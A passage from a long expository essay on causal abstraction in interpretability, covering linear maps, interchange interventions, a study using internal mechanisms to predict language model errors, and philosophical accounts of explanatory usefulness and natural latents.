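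Under the ability test, two models are equally good if they give the same correct answers. Having several explanations becomes a problem when they differ on a question someone wants answered, such as what would happen if a certain unit failed. Researchers can then settle the question by making that unit fail.

### Allowing only linear maps

The most common remedy is to allow only linear translations. The next layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can extract a linearly stored quantity directly. A linear map also can't perform much of the algorithm's computation, since no rotation can compute whether two numbers are equal.

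A linear translation can still be hard for a person to work with. A rotation of a layer with 1,000 units, for example, takes 499,500 separate numbers to specify. That needn't matter, because a computer can apply the rotation, just as a thermometer saves us from averaging the energies of molecules. The high-level model has to be short enough for a person to use, whereas the translation is limited to make sure that the answers come from the system.

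A ban on non-linear maps excludes the second circuit. In ordinary arithmetic its translation is

$$B_2=1-D_1-D_2+2D_1D_2,$$

and the product of $D_1$ and $D_2$ makes it non-linear. In arithmetic with only 0 and 1, where $1+1=0$, the same translation is $B_2=1+D_1+D_2$, which has no product. What counts as linear depends on the arithmetic, but for a neural network the choice is easy, since its units add and multiply ordinary numbers.

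A rule that only linear maps count would miss information that some networks store in non-linear ways. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude. They knew of no high-level variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, but they expect researchers to encounter more complex geometries, and cite two papers from 2026 on the subject. Researchers also can't use the rule to test whether networks store information linearly, because the rule assumes that they do.

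Linear maps aren't completely safe either. In the language task they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so Sutter and colleagues suspected that a linear map can also learn part of the task. Other researchers have argued that an intervention on a linear subspace can activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use, so that the experiment succeeds but gives a false picture of the mechanism. According to Méloux and colleagues, defenders of the method replied in part that such an explanation still lets people predict and control the network. That reply may not satisfy everyone, because control is also perfect in the second circuit.

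### Charging for the map

One could allow complicated maps but penalize their complexity. The two-part code, which adds the length of a model to the length of its exceptions, would get a third part for the length of the map. A complicated map would then reduce the total only if it removed enough exceptions to offset its own length.

Interpretability researchers have had this argument before about *probes*, small programs trained to read some piece of information, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's hidden states. A complex probe may memorise the answers instead of finding them in the network. Sutter and colleagues list several proposals that did not settle that debate, including controls for how much a probe can memorise, graphs of accuracy against complexity, and scoring probes by description length.

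Description length may not rule out the translation used in the proof, because that translation has a short description, at least when the number of inputs is finite. It tries every input until one produces the given hidden state. If the labels disagree, it runs the algorithm and chooses an unused state with the right answer. Specifying a rotation of just 16 units takes 120 numbers, so the proof's translation may be no longer than a legitimate one. However, it takes far more computation to apply, and it contains a copy of the algorithm. A penalty on computing time would detect the extra computation better than a penalty on description length.

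Comparing a trained network with a random one takes less work. If the same kind of translation does equally well on both, its score is not evidence of what the trained network has learned. By this standard, we learn nothing about the language models from the eight-layer maps, but we do learn something from the linear maps, because their scores rose as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this reasoning appealing and are inclined to favour linear storage in this case, but they admit that they can't justify it formally. They recommend deciding case by case.

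### Requiring natural variables

One could also require that the high-level variables correspond to natural parts or properties of the system. This requirement directly addresses the second circuit, where the comparison of inputs 3 and 4 exists only as a combination of a final answer and an idle variable.

Counting only a neural network's individual units as natural variables excludes too much, though they are the obvious candidates. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, the identity map generally did worst, and the circuit that fits a trained network after a rotation may not fit any groups of units. Some philosophers would instead admit only variables that represent something, such as "these two shapes are the same". But what an internal state represents may depend on its causal role, in which case we need to know which algorithm the system runs before we can say what its states represent.

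Geiger, Harding and Icard add that a requirement of naturalness has to come from outside the interventionist account of explanation. If explaining means answering what-if questions and supporting control, even an unnatural translation succeeds, because every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart with the predicted effect.

It may still be possible to define naturalness in terms of interventions. A model would count as natural if it gave the right answers about the changes the system is likely to undergo, such as noise, damage, or a change to a single connection. In the second circuit, a fault in $D_1$ is a likely change, but a fault that holds $D_1$ at 0 and also gives $D_2$ a new function is not. This definition makes naturalness depend on the circumstances, but it gives researchers something to test.

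### Accepting that implementation is cheap

Geiger, Harding and Icard do not restrict the definition. They are inclined to accept that a system implements an algorithm whenever *some* translation makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of it, and they read the theorem partly as a method for controlling a system. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. Which maps to permit is then a question for the theory of good explanation, and the answer may differ between brains and artificial networks, or from one task to another.

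This keeps the definition independent of disputes about how networks store information, but it makes "the network implements this algorithm" a very weak claim. A researcher who reports a perfect interchange intervention accuracy still has to show that the algorithm is worth knowing about. For a single system with a fixed list of inputs, Geiger, Harding and Icard find it hard to see what more anyone could ask for. But more is needed for the second circuit, which has only sixteen inputs and still gives a different result from the original when $D_1$ fails. Their position is more convincing for systems that people will use on untried inputs, where a map that contains the answers to known cases may not help with a new one.

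## The view that a useful abstraction predicts new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard judge an abstraction largely by whether it helps people predict what a system will do in new circumstances. They would accept any translation that gives control over one fixed behaviour if people wanted to understand only that behaviour, but people almost never do. People see only a small sample of what a system does, and they may also want to know how it will behave after further learning, such as after developers fine-tune a language model (train it further on new data). A task such as summarising text also has no complete list of instances, and often no exact definition.

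### Shapes, faces and arrows

Their example is a child who does the "same relation" task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. She can also tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down, but she has never done the task with arrows. If she uses the three-gate circuit, she should manage the task with shapes and arrows straight away, because she only has to treat "up" and "down" as values of the third and fourth inputs. The gate that compared faces then compares directions, and the last gate works as before.

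A table of her answers about shapes and faces has no rows for arrows, so it can't be used to predict her answers about them. If she fails, Geiger, Harding and Icard would conclude that the first test didn't measure the general ability. The internal state that matches $B_2$ would then represent sameness only within a limited domain, such as faces.

Her success would support the circuit less strongly than her failure would count against it, because the even-number rule also gives the right answers for arrows if we code "up" as 1 and "down" as 0. We can tell the two models apart with a left arrow. Under the circuit, a circle and a square go with an up arrow and a left arrow, because both pairs differ. The even-number rule has to count a left arrow as either 1 or 0, so it treats "left" as the same as either "up" or "down".

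### States native to the system

The circuit's prediction is correct only if the new input puts the right value into the right internal state. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore also require that the states carrying the algorithm be native to how the system works. They see little hope that new inputs will put the right values into the right states if a translation picks out states that are foreign to the system.

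They don't define "native" exactly, but their second circuit, which a short translation turns into the original, helps explain it. Suppose both circuits now have to learn about arrows from examples, and each stores its functions as tables and fills in new rows as it learns. A teacher gives four examples with the right answers, one for each pair of arrows. In the original circuit, the answer and the known comparison of shapes together determine $B_2$ for each pair of arrows. Four examples therefore complete $B_2$'s table, and the circuit then gets all sixteen combinations of shapes and arrows right. In the second circuit, $D_2$ depends on all four inputs, so its table needs sixteen new rows, and the examples fill only four. The circuit has to guess the other twelve, so on average it gets ten of the sixteen right.

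Someone who believed that the second circuit ran the original algorithm would have correctly predicted the effect of every intervention before the lesson, but not what the circuit would learn from it. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore say that predicting further learning requires some knowledge of *how* the system learns, which no abstraction of its present behaviour provides.

### Is simplicity a criterion or a clue?

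When people guess which algorithm a system uses, they tend to propose a compact and general one. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that this habit may work well for the systems people study, because a learner that must handle unseen cases may also tend towards compact solutions. They cite studies in which people and artificial networks generalize as if they preferred short descriptions, and suggestive evidence that networks begin to generalize as an algorithm gradually replaces memorised answers in their hidden layers.

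Such a learner should favour the circuit more strongly the wider the range of cases it has met. With two kinds of object, listing the circuit's gates takes 30 bits and listing the sixteen answers takes only 16, so memorising is the shorter solution. With three kinds, the circuit takes 40 bits and the answers take 81, and with ten, the circuit takes 222 and the answers take 10,000. The circuit's list gets longer because the first two gates need a row for every pair of kinds, but the wiring stays the same. A child who has practised with many kinds of object is therefore more likely to succeed with arrows than one who has seen only two shapes and two faces.

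On this argument, simplicity is evidence that a model is right, not part of what makes it useful. That evidence depends on the assumption that the system had to learn a general solution. If an engineer instead loaded a table of 10,000 answers into a computer, the simple circuit would wrongly predict how the machine handles an eleventh kind of object. This view favours a long model over a short one if the long model predicts new cases better and people can still use it.

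### Predicting when a language model will be wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether an abstraction found on ordinary inputs helps to predict mistakes on altered ones. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from 2024, and gave it five tasks:

- naming whichever of two people a sentence mentions only once
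- judging whether a price lies between two limits
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- obeying an instruction to reveal nothing about the Harry Potter books

For each task, they took a high-level model from earlier research and used linear maps to locate its key variable inside the network, testing only inputs the network had answered correctly. They then altered each task in two ways that made the network less accurate but didn't change the correct method for solving it. For example, they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign.

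Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, uses interchange interventions. In the names task, the key variable records whether the unrepeated name comes first or second. Suppose the test sentence mentions Alice and Ben and then Ben again, so the answer is "Alice", the first name. The researchers copy the internal value from this run into a run on a sentence that the network is known to get right, such as one about Carl and Dana in which Carl appears twice. The network would normally answer "Dana", but with the copied value it should answer "Carl". They repeat this with $k$ different sentences:

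$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{number of runs that give the answer the high-level model predicts}}{k}.$$

A high score suggests that the network handled the test sentence by its usual method, so its answer is probably right.

Huang and colleagues compared this with two standard approaches. One uses the network's confidence, which is the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. The other trains a probe on examples of right and wrong answers to detect mistakes from the network's internal activity, typically at the end of the prompt. They measured each method by the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows one altered version of each task.

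| Task and alteration | Network's accuracy | Confidence (best version) | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, with a lira sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, with Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Cities, in Japanese | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Exam questions, with a misleading fifth option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
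| Harry Potter, with the request reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings and raised the average score by almost 14 per cent over earlier methods. It had no such lead on ordinary inputs. The probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.955 on ordinary price questions, compared with 0.907 for simulation, but the probe's score fell to 0.627 when the currency changed.

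A series of tests on the cities task shows the same pattern emerging gradually. Each prompt began with two example cities from one country and then asked about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the network was right 89 per cent of the time, and both confidence and simulation scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the network was right 72 per cent of the time, and confidence scored at most 0.74, while simulation still scored 0.93.

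The advantage was smallest where the researchers knew least about the mechanism. For the exam questions, they had a model of how the network selects an option but not of how it reasons about law or algebra. On ordinary exam questions, confidence did slightly better than simulation (0.810 against 0.785).

These results support the claim that an abstraction found on familiar inputs carries information about unfamiliar ones. They less directly support the claim that it helps a person understand the network, because the method runs the network many times for each prediction, and understanding in the sense used here means answering without running it. Huang and colleagues also tested only one high-level model for each task, so their scores don't show whether a shorter or longer one would have done better.

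Huang and colleagues did compare different places in the network where the same high-level variable might be. Places with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally gave better predictions of the network's mistakes, but not once the accuracy was close to 100 per cent. Some states in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the network computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. When two candidates have similar interchange intervention accuracy, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that better predicts the network's behaviour.

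### An abstraction that names the wrong cause

The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives an example of how an abstraction can pass every test on a restricted set of inputs and still mislead. The low-level system has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The variable $X_3$ copies $X_1$, and the output $X_5$ copies $X_3$, so $X_2$ has no effect on the output. But the only possible inputs in the example are $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal.

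The high-level model is a chain in which $Y_2$ copies $Y_1$ and $Y_3$ copies $Y_2$. The abstraction map correctly sets $Y_2$ from $X_3$ and $Y_3$ from $X_5$, but it sets $Y_1$ from $X_2$, the input that has no effect.

| Inputs $X_1, X_2$ | Intervention on $X_3$ | System after the map: $Y_1, Y_2, Y_3$ | High-level model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0 | Set to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
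| 1, 1 | None | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | Set to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 (not on the list) | None | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The abstraction is exact for the permitted inputs, but anyone who reads it will think that $X_2$ causes the output. The error appears once the inputs can differ.

We can't detect this mistake by comparing how simple the two abstractions are. The correct abstraction uses the same high-level chain and differs only in setting $Y_1$ from $X_1$, so its map is just as simple. Both maps are linear and pick out individual variables of the system. To tell which abstraction is right, we need a case in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ.

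One commenter replied that every causal model depends on assumptions about its inputs. For any abstraction and any finite list of inputs, one can construct another low-level system that behaves identically on the list but differently on one further input, where the abstraction fails. The post's author agreed and found this unsurprising. The author's objection was that the abstraction misdescribes the mechanism even on the two permitted inputs, and the failure on 1, 0 only reveals this error.

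Another commenter wanted to keep explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs, because networks often learn methods that work in typical cases and fail on contrived ones. Such an explanation should state its conditions, here "provided that $X_1=X_2$". The author answered that this condition makes the predictions correct but doesn't make the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

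The condition does make the abstraction accurate. Saying that $X_2$ causes the output means that changing $X_2$ alone could change the output, and the conditional version no longer covers that change. But with the correct map we can answer every question that we can answer with the conditional version, and also the question about changing one input alone. The correct map is therefore the better explanation by the standard of what-if questions, and the author is right that the first explanation was already flawed before anyone tried a new input.

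### When unseen test data are not new enough

Machine-learning researchers usually check a prediction on held-out data, which are examples of the same kind as the training data but not used in training. This test is too weak for an abstraction with a flexible map. Sutter and colleagues reported perfect scores on held-out swaps for language models with random weights. They compare the map in their proof, which fits any algorithm to almost any network, to extreme overfitting. But the maps they trained did work on unseen data, and they leave open why.

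In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew the right algorithm for each network in advance, because they had trained some networks to use one algorithm and others to use a second. The task involves six objects, and the answer is "yes" if objects 3 and 4 match and at least one of the pairs 1 and 2 or 5 and 6 matches. The first algorithm checks whether 1 and 2 match and 3 and 4 match, checks whether 3 and 4 match and 5 and 6 match, and answers "yes" if either check succeeds. The second checks 3 and 4 only once, and answers "yes" if they match and either of the other two pairs does.

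With linear maps, the algorithm that a network had learned scored almost perfectly in the relevant layer, while the alternative algorithm scored about 75 per cent in one case and 65 per cent in the other. The difference almost disappeared with non-linear maps, even though the researchers again tested on held-out swaps.

A likely reason is that a flexible map can learn the algorithm from the million or so swaps it trains on, so success on further swaps may reveal little about the network. In the smallest language model with random weights, the map's error stayed level for about 2,000 training steps and then dropped suddenly. Sutter and colleagues describe this as grokking, a delayed jump in performance that some networks show when learning a task.

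They found a better test by changing the names in the language task. In the main experiment, the training and test data shared no sentences but could share names. When the two sets shared no names either, even complex maps failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the fully trained model, a non-linear map still scored 100 per cent and a linear map did reasonably well.

For a new sentence about familiar names, the map can reuse what it has learned about those names. For an unfamiliar name, the map works only if the network stores the name's position in the same way as before. Showing the child arrows is the same kind of test, because an observer can't tell from earlier practice with faces how she represents directions.

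A real test therefore needs to include something that was not used to fit the map, and researchers have to finalize the map before they run the test. The rival explanations should also predict different outcomes, as the two maps in the puzzle do for the input 1, 0. It helps if the network sometimes fails, because a model that always predicts success will look good on a network that is nearly always right.

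The test on Chinese names in the study by Huang and colleagues meets most of these conditions. The researchers located the position variable using common American names, then applied it unchanged to the names of ancient Chinese poets. The network made mistakes with these names about one time in six. The result would be stronger if they had tested a rival algorithm the same way and it had failed. Even then, a variable that works for Chinese names might not work for a story with three characters, so researchers should draw their new cases from situations where people will use the system.

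## The view that usefulness depends on the person and the purpose

People use a system in different situations, so the model that helps them most may also differ. An engineer repairing a calculator needs to know the voltages in its circuits, while a shopkeeper adding up a bill needs only the numbers. Some philosophers conclude that whether a model is illuminating depends on a person's skills and what they want to do with the system. On this view, simplicity is worth having only when it helps that person.

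### Intelligibility and causal patterns

The philosopher Henk de Regt calls a theory *intelligible* to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without making exact calculations. For example, someone who pictures a gas as molecules flying about in a sealed container can see that heating the gas makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. The theory is intelligible to that person even if they couldn't calculate how much the pressure rises.

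This makes intelligibility a relation between a theory and its users. A physicist who thinks in pictures and one who thinks in equations may find different versions of the same theory intelligible, and training can change which versions each of them finds intelligible. De Regt's standard is similar to requiring that a person can answer what-if questions without running the low-level system, but it is easier to meet because the person only has to get the general character of the answer right.

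Angela Potochnik argues that an explanation's usefulness also depends on the person's purpose. In her view, people explain an event by citing a *causal pattern*, a regularity in how certain factors affect an outcome. The regularity may hold only within limits and have exceptions. Every event fits many causal patterns. One biologist may explain a moth's dark wings by the advantage of camouflage, and another by the genes that produce the pigment. Since nobody can list every factor that contributed to the wings, each biologist picks the pattern that bears on their own research.

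### Five dimensions of explanatory power

Ylikoski and Kuorikoski (2010), in *Dissecting explanatory power*, divide the goodness of an explanation into five dimensions:

- *non-sensitivity*: how much conditions can change before the explanation stops holding
- *precision*: how exactly it specifies the outcome
- *factual accuracy*: how free it is of false assumptions
- *degree of integration*: how well it connects with other theories
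- *cognitive salience*: how easily people can follow the reasoning, see what it implies and notice where it stops applying

Knowles and Saatsi (2019), in *Mathematics and Explanatory Generality*, use the tides to illustrate non-sensitivity and integration. Newton's explanation is fairly non-sensitive, because it would still hold if the sun and moon had different masses or positions. William Thomson later connected the theory of tides to Fourier analysis, a general method for breaking a pattern into regular waves. This integration let people answer many new questions about the tides in particular places.

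Ylikoski and Kuorikoski emphasise that the five dimensions often conflict, as explanations of tides show. A model of one harbour can predict the water level more precisely if it includes the shape of the seabed, but it then fails when a storm moves the sand. Using Fourier analysis makes the theory harder to follow for anyone who hasn't studied that method. Assuming that an ocean of even depth covers the whole Earth makes the reasoning easier but the explanation less accurate.

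Ylikoski and Kuorikoski explain why these qualities matter by looking at which what-if questions an explanation helps people answer, and how important those questions are in theory or in practice. A harbour master and an astronomer can therefore disagree about which explanation of the tides is better without either being mistaken. Even on a single quality, such as sensitivity, it may not be possible to rank two explanations. By their definition, one explanation is strictly less sensitive than another only if it holds under every change that the other does, and at least one more. If one model of the harbour holds after storms but not dredging, and another holds after dredging but not storms, somebody has to decide which kind of change matters.

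An explanation can gain cognitive salience, becoming easier to reason with, while its content stays the same. In an example from Knowles and Saatsi, a philosopher keeps failing to divide 23 ideas evenly among three sections of a paper, because 23 isn't divisible by 3. They argue that one could state how success depends on the number of ideas without using arithmetic, and as generally as the explanation needs, but that people would find the statement much harder to reason with. In their view, mathematics contributes to the generality of such explanations only by making that generality usable by creatures like us.

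### Two best models of one river

Two people can need different abstractions of the same system. Suppose two streams meet above a town. On any day, each stream is equally likely to be high or low, independently of the other. The town floods if both are high, and a cross-current makes the ferry crossing dangerous if exactly one is high.

The town's engineer can prevent all flood damage by putting up barriers, which costs £400 a day. A flood without barriers costs £4,000. The ferry operator can cancel the day's crossings, which also costs £400. Sailing in a cross-current causes an average of £4,000 in damage.

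Suppose each of them wants a high-level model with a single yes-or-no cause. One model has the cause "both streams are high" and the effect "flood". The other has the cause "exactly one stream is high" and the effect "cross-current". Each model is exactly faithful for its effect, even if somebody sets the streams by opening or closing sluices. The two models are also the same size, each with two variables, one connection and a four-row table for the abstraction map.

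| What the person knows each morning | Engineer's average daily cost | Ferry operator's average daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £400 | £400 |
| Whether both streams are high | £100 | £300 |
| Whether exactly one stream is high | £200 | £200 |
| How many streams are high | £100 | £200 |
| The state of each stream | £100 | £200 |

Without information, both people take precautions every day, since the risk costs more than £400 on average. If the engineer knows whether both streams are high, she puts up barriers one day in four. If she knows only whether exactly one is high, she can leave the barriers down when it is but needs them the other half of the time. The ferry operator needs to cancel on half of all days. If he knows only whether both streams are high, he can safely sail when they are but has to cancel on the other three days in four.

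If $c(a,x)$ is the cost of action $a$ when the streams are in state $x$, the value of knowing the high-level state $\tau(x)$ is

$$V(\tau)=\min_a \mathbb{E}[c(a,x)]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[c(a,x)\mid \tau(x)]\Big].$$

The value of a piece of information is the average cost of the best fixed action minus the average cost when the person can adapt to what they know. Knowing whether both streams are high is worth £300 a day to the engineer and £100 to the ferry operator. Knowing whether exactly one is high is worth £200 a day to each of them. The engineer should therefore choose the first model and the ferry operator the second, which could not be determined from the models' length.

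The philosopher David Kinney uses decision theory to determine how detailed a causal explanation should be. He argues that the right amount of detail depends on how valuable the information is to a particular person making a particular decision.

By this value alone, a coarse model is never better than a complete one. In standard decision theory, free information can't make a person's best choice worse on average, and in the river example, someone who knows the state of each stream does as well as anyone. A coarser model is better only when the extra detail has a drawback, such as the cost of another gauge or the effort of remembering more cases.

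Someone who advises both people can't rely on either yes-or-no model and needs a three-valued variable for how many streams are high. As with Hitchcock's falling picture, a model that serves more purposes needs finer distinctions.

### Explanation as communication

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, develop a similar idea for conversations. A listener, Bob, asks why something happened. He is unsure which of several causal models is correct, and he has a choice to make. A speaker, Alice, knows the correct model and answers by naming a cause. Her explanation is good to the extent that it improves his choice:

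$$\text{goodness}=\text{his expected reward after the explanation}-\text{his expected reward without it}.$$

In the main example, a thatched house has burned down during a drought. Bob thinks the cause may have been the thatch alone, the drought alone, the two together, or either one being enough, and considers these four possibilities equally likely. In fact, a fire needs both. The answer "because the roof was thatched" rules out drought alone, and "because there was a drought" rules out thatch alone, so the two answers are equally informative. But the answer about thatch is more useful to Bob if he is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof, and the answer about drought is more useful if he is deciding whether to move to a wetter area.

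The numbers in the paper don't quite illustrate this. Replacing the roof scores 0, and keeping it scores 1 if thatch plays no part in fires and −1 if it does. Thatch plays a part in three of the four possibilities, so if Bob always chose the option that looked best, he would replace his roof whatever Alice said. Her answers differ in value only if he sometimes chooses the option that looks worse.

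The example works if the score for replacing the roof is changed slightly, to −0.6. Before Bob hears anything, keeping the roof has an expected score of −0.5, so he keeps it. After the answer about thatch, the expected score for keeping it falls to −1, so he replaces it and scores −0.6 instead of −1, a gain of 0.4. After the answer about drought, the expected score for keeping it rises to −0.33, so he keeps it and gains nothing. If moving away also scores −0.6, the values of the two answers are reversed for the decision about moving.

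Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener will do with an explanation. For such cases, Harding and colleagues imagine the listener playing a "manipulation game", in which he picks one variable to change and scores a point in every situation where changing it would change the outcome. Suppose one house in ten is thatched and there is a drought six years in ten. If a fire needs both thatch and drought, changing the roof makes a difference 60 per cent of the time and changing the weather only 10 per cent, so the speaker should mention the thatch. If either is enough to cause a fire, changing the roof makes a difference 40 per cent of the time and changing the weather 90 per cent, so the speaker should mention the drought. Harding and colleagues report that people choose causes in the same way, citing the unusual one when an effect needs both and the usual one when either is enough.

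On this view, an answer's length counts against its usefulness. Suppose two of Bob's roommates have drunk his milk and he wants to confront whoever took it. Naming both takes longer than naming one, but it tells him everyone he needs to talk to. When he is thinking about his roof, "thatch and drought" is longer than "thatch" and no more useful. So a shorter explanation is better if the extra words wouldn't improve the listener's choice enough to justify the effort.

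In this account, every possibility Bob considers has the same variables, and he is unsure only about their values and how they are connected. This limitation matters a great deal for causal abstraction, because a high-level model of a brain or a neural network introduces variables the listener didn't know about. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they do this.

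### Three things that make a model usable

Cognitive salience combines several qualities that a model can have separately. The model may use concepts its user already has, have parts the user can consider one at a time, or have steps the user can follow in their head.

Even when two explanations describe the same event, their usefulness depends partly on whether the person is familiar with their concepts. Harding and colleagues discuss an example in which a short circuit caused a fire and was also the most noteworthy event of the year. "The short circuit caused the fire" is normally a better explanation than "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire". But if Bob remembers the event and doesn't know that it's called a short circuit, he learns more from the second explanation.

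A model can use only familiar concepts and still have parts that nobody can consider separately. Suppose eight yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the soil has been treated with lime, affect a farmer's crop. If each condition adds or removes a fixed amount, the farmer needs only nine numbers (a starting yield and eight effects), and she can consider the effect of lime by itself, as she could in any linear model. But if the effect of each condition depends on all the others, she needs 256 numbers, one for every combination, and she can't say what lime does in general even though she knows what it is.

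A mortgage model has familiar concepts and separate parts but, like Rule 110, too many steps to work through in one's head. Calculating the debt after twenty years means adding a month's interest and subtracting a payment 240 times. The borrower can still see that a higher interest rate would slow repayment, so the model is intelligible in de Regt's sense even though exact answers require a formula or a computer.

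These obstacles need different remedies. People can learn new concepts, and computers can do long calculations. Interactions between parts are harder to deal with, because the remedy may be to find a different set of variables in which the parts interact less, and such a set may not exist.

### Information that matters far away

People share concepts easily, which would be hard if every person and purpose required its own model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out the possible meanings before hearing it. This suggests that something other than individual purposes shapes concepts, though it doesn't show that every kind of observer would arrive at the same ones, since human babies have similar brains and surroundings.

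Wentworth had earlier proposed that a good abstraction of a thing keeps only the information that is relevant far away from it. When someone types "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages in the processor affect only what happens within a few microns. Everything farther away, including the screen, depends only on the numbers those voltages represent.

The gravity of two equal stars provides an example that is easy to calculate. If an observer in line with both stars is as far from their midpoint as the stars are from each other, their combined pull is 2.2 times that of a single star with their total mass at the midpoint. At ten times that distance, the difference is about 0.75 per cent, and at a hundred times, it is less than 0.01 per cent. Distant observers can therefore describe the pair by its total mass and its centre, whatever they want to know about its pull.

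In symbols, a summary $f(X)$ of a thing $X$ is good enough if, for everything $Y$ that is far from $X$,

$$\Pr(Y\mid X)=\Pr(Y\mid f(X)).$$

Wentworth's causal version is Woodward's conditional irrelevance, limited to effects on things far away.

The proposal explains why many observers would agree, since most of us are far from most of the things we talk about. But it still depends partly on purposes, since Wentworth allows that what counts as "near" may vary with the application. For the engineer repairing the calculator, the voltages are near enough to matter.

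### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell give exact conditions under which one observer's concept must be available to another. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once we know $\Lambda$, neither part gives any further information about the other.
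- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so that $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. We can estimate it accurately from any reasonably large region of the gas. Once we know it, the detailed state of one region gives almost no further information about the state of another region some distance away.

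Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is natural and Bob's latent satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines the value of $\Lambda$. Each part of the world contains enough information to work out $\Lambda$, so the two parts share that information. Bob's latent accounts for everything the parts have in common, so it must contain $\Lambda$. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in how Alice and Bob label their values.

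They also prove that no other kind of latent has this guarantee. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because once we know $X_1$, learning $X_2$ adds no information about $X_1$. He could equally use $X_2$. Since the guarantee requires both choices to determine Alice's latent, she must be able to work it out from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Exact natural latents are rare. Suppose two instruments each show "hot" or "cold" and agree 90 per cent of the time. The only quantity we can work out with certainty from either reading alone is a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the instruments usually agree. The theorems therefore allow small errors.

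In one example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. She starts by thinking that every bias is equally likely. She can almost always tell the majority in the first batch from the second, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The coin's bias explains everything the two batches have in common, so by the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

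The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and if Bob's latent accounts for the whole connection between those parts. Even then, the theorem concerns how much information his latent contains, not how much work he would need to extract it. Because the theorem is about predictions rather than interventions, a natural latent isn't automatically part of a faithful causal model.

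In the river example, the two streams are independent, so the only natural latent between them is a constant, which helps neither the engineer nor the ferry operator. But suppose two gauges downstream each show how many streams are high, along with unrelated local ripples. The number of high streams is then a natural latent between the gauges, and both people can use it. The engineer's model merges the values 0 and 1, and the ferry operator's merges 0 and 2. Different observers may therefore share a concept because of how the world is arranged, and simplify it differently for their own purposes. A shared concept won't always be enough, though. Someone who has to repair a sluice needs to know which stream is high, and the gauges don't show that.

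### Is understanding a matter of taste?

If the best explanation depends on who is asking, it may seem that any explanation can be the best one for someone who likes it. In 1987, Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a similar objection to Bas van Fraassen's view that context determines what is relevant to a why-question. They argued that unless something restricts relevance, anything can explain anything.

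Harding and colleagues answer that a purpose can only select among real causes. They discuss the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson's example of a fatal road accident, in which a doctor cites the victim's bleeding, a lawyer the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake, and a town planner the tall bushes at the corner. All four causes belong to one causal model of the accident, and each person cites the part that their audience can use.

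Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, makes the same point by separating two dimensions of an explanation. The *factive* dimension is how much true information it contains about what the outcome depends on. The *pragmatic* dimension is how well people can use it to gain understanding. Training, skill and the limits of memory affect only the pragmatic dimension. If understanding is the ability to make correct what-if inferences, an explanation with no true information can't provide it, however easy it is to follow.

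The river example also shows that a fact can be relative to a person without being up to them. A ferry operator who uses the engineer's model because he finds it more elegant will still pay £100 a day more than he needs to, and anyone who knows his costs can work that out.

But this answer assumes that people have definite purposes, and people often don't know what they will need to ask later. The engineer's yes-or-no model serves her well until the town also puts her in charge of the ferry. If that is likely, she should learn the slightly longer model now. A less common difficulty, which Harding and colleagues accept, is that the best explanation for someone with very unusual beliefs or aims may lack the usual virtues.

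## The view that some systems have no simple and faithful abstraction

The engineer and the ferry operator could each pick a short model because the river has several. For some systems, every model small enough for people to use may be badly wrong or leave out what they want to know. If people can understand systems only through models that small, they can't understand these ones.

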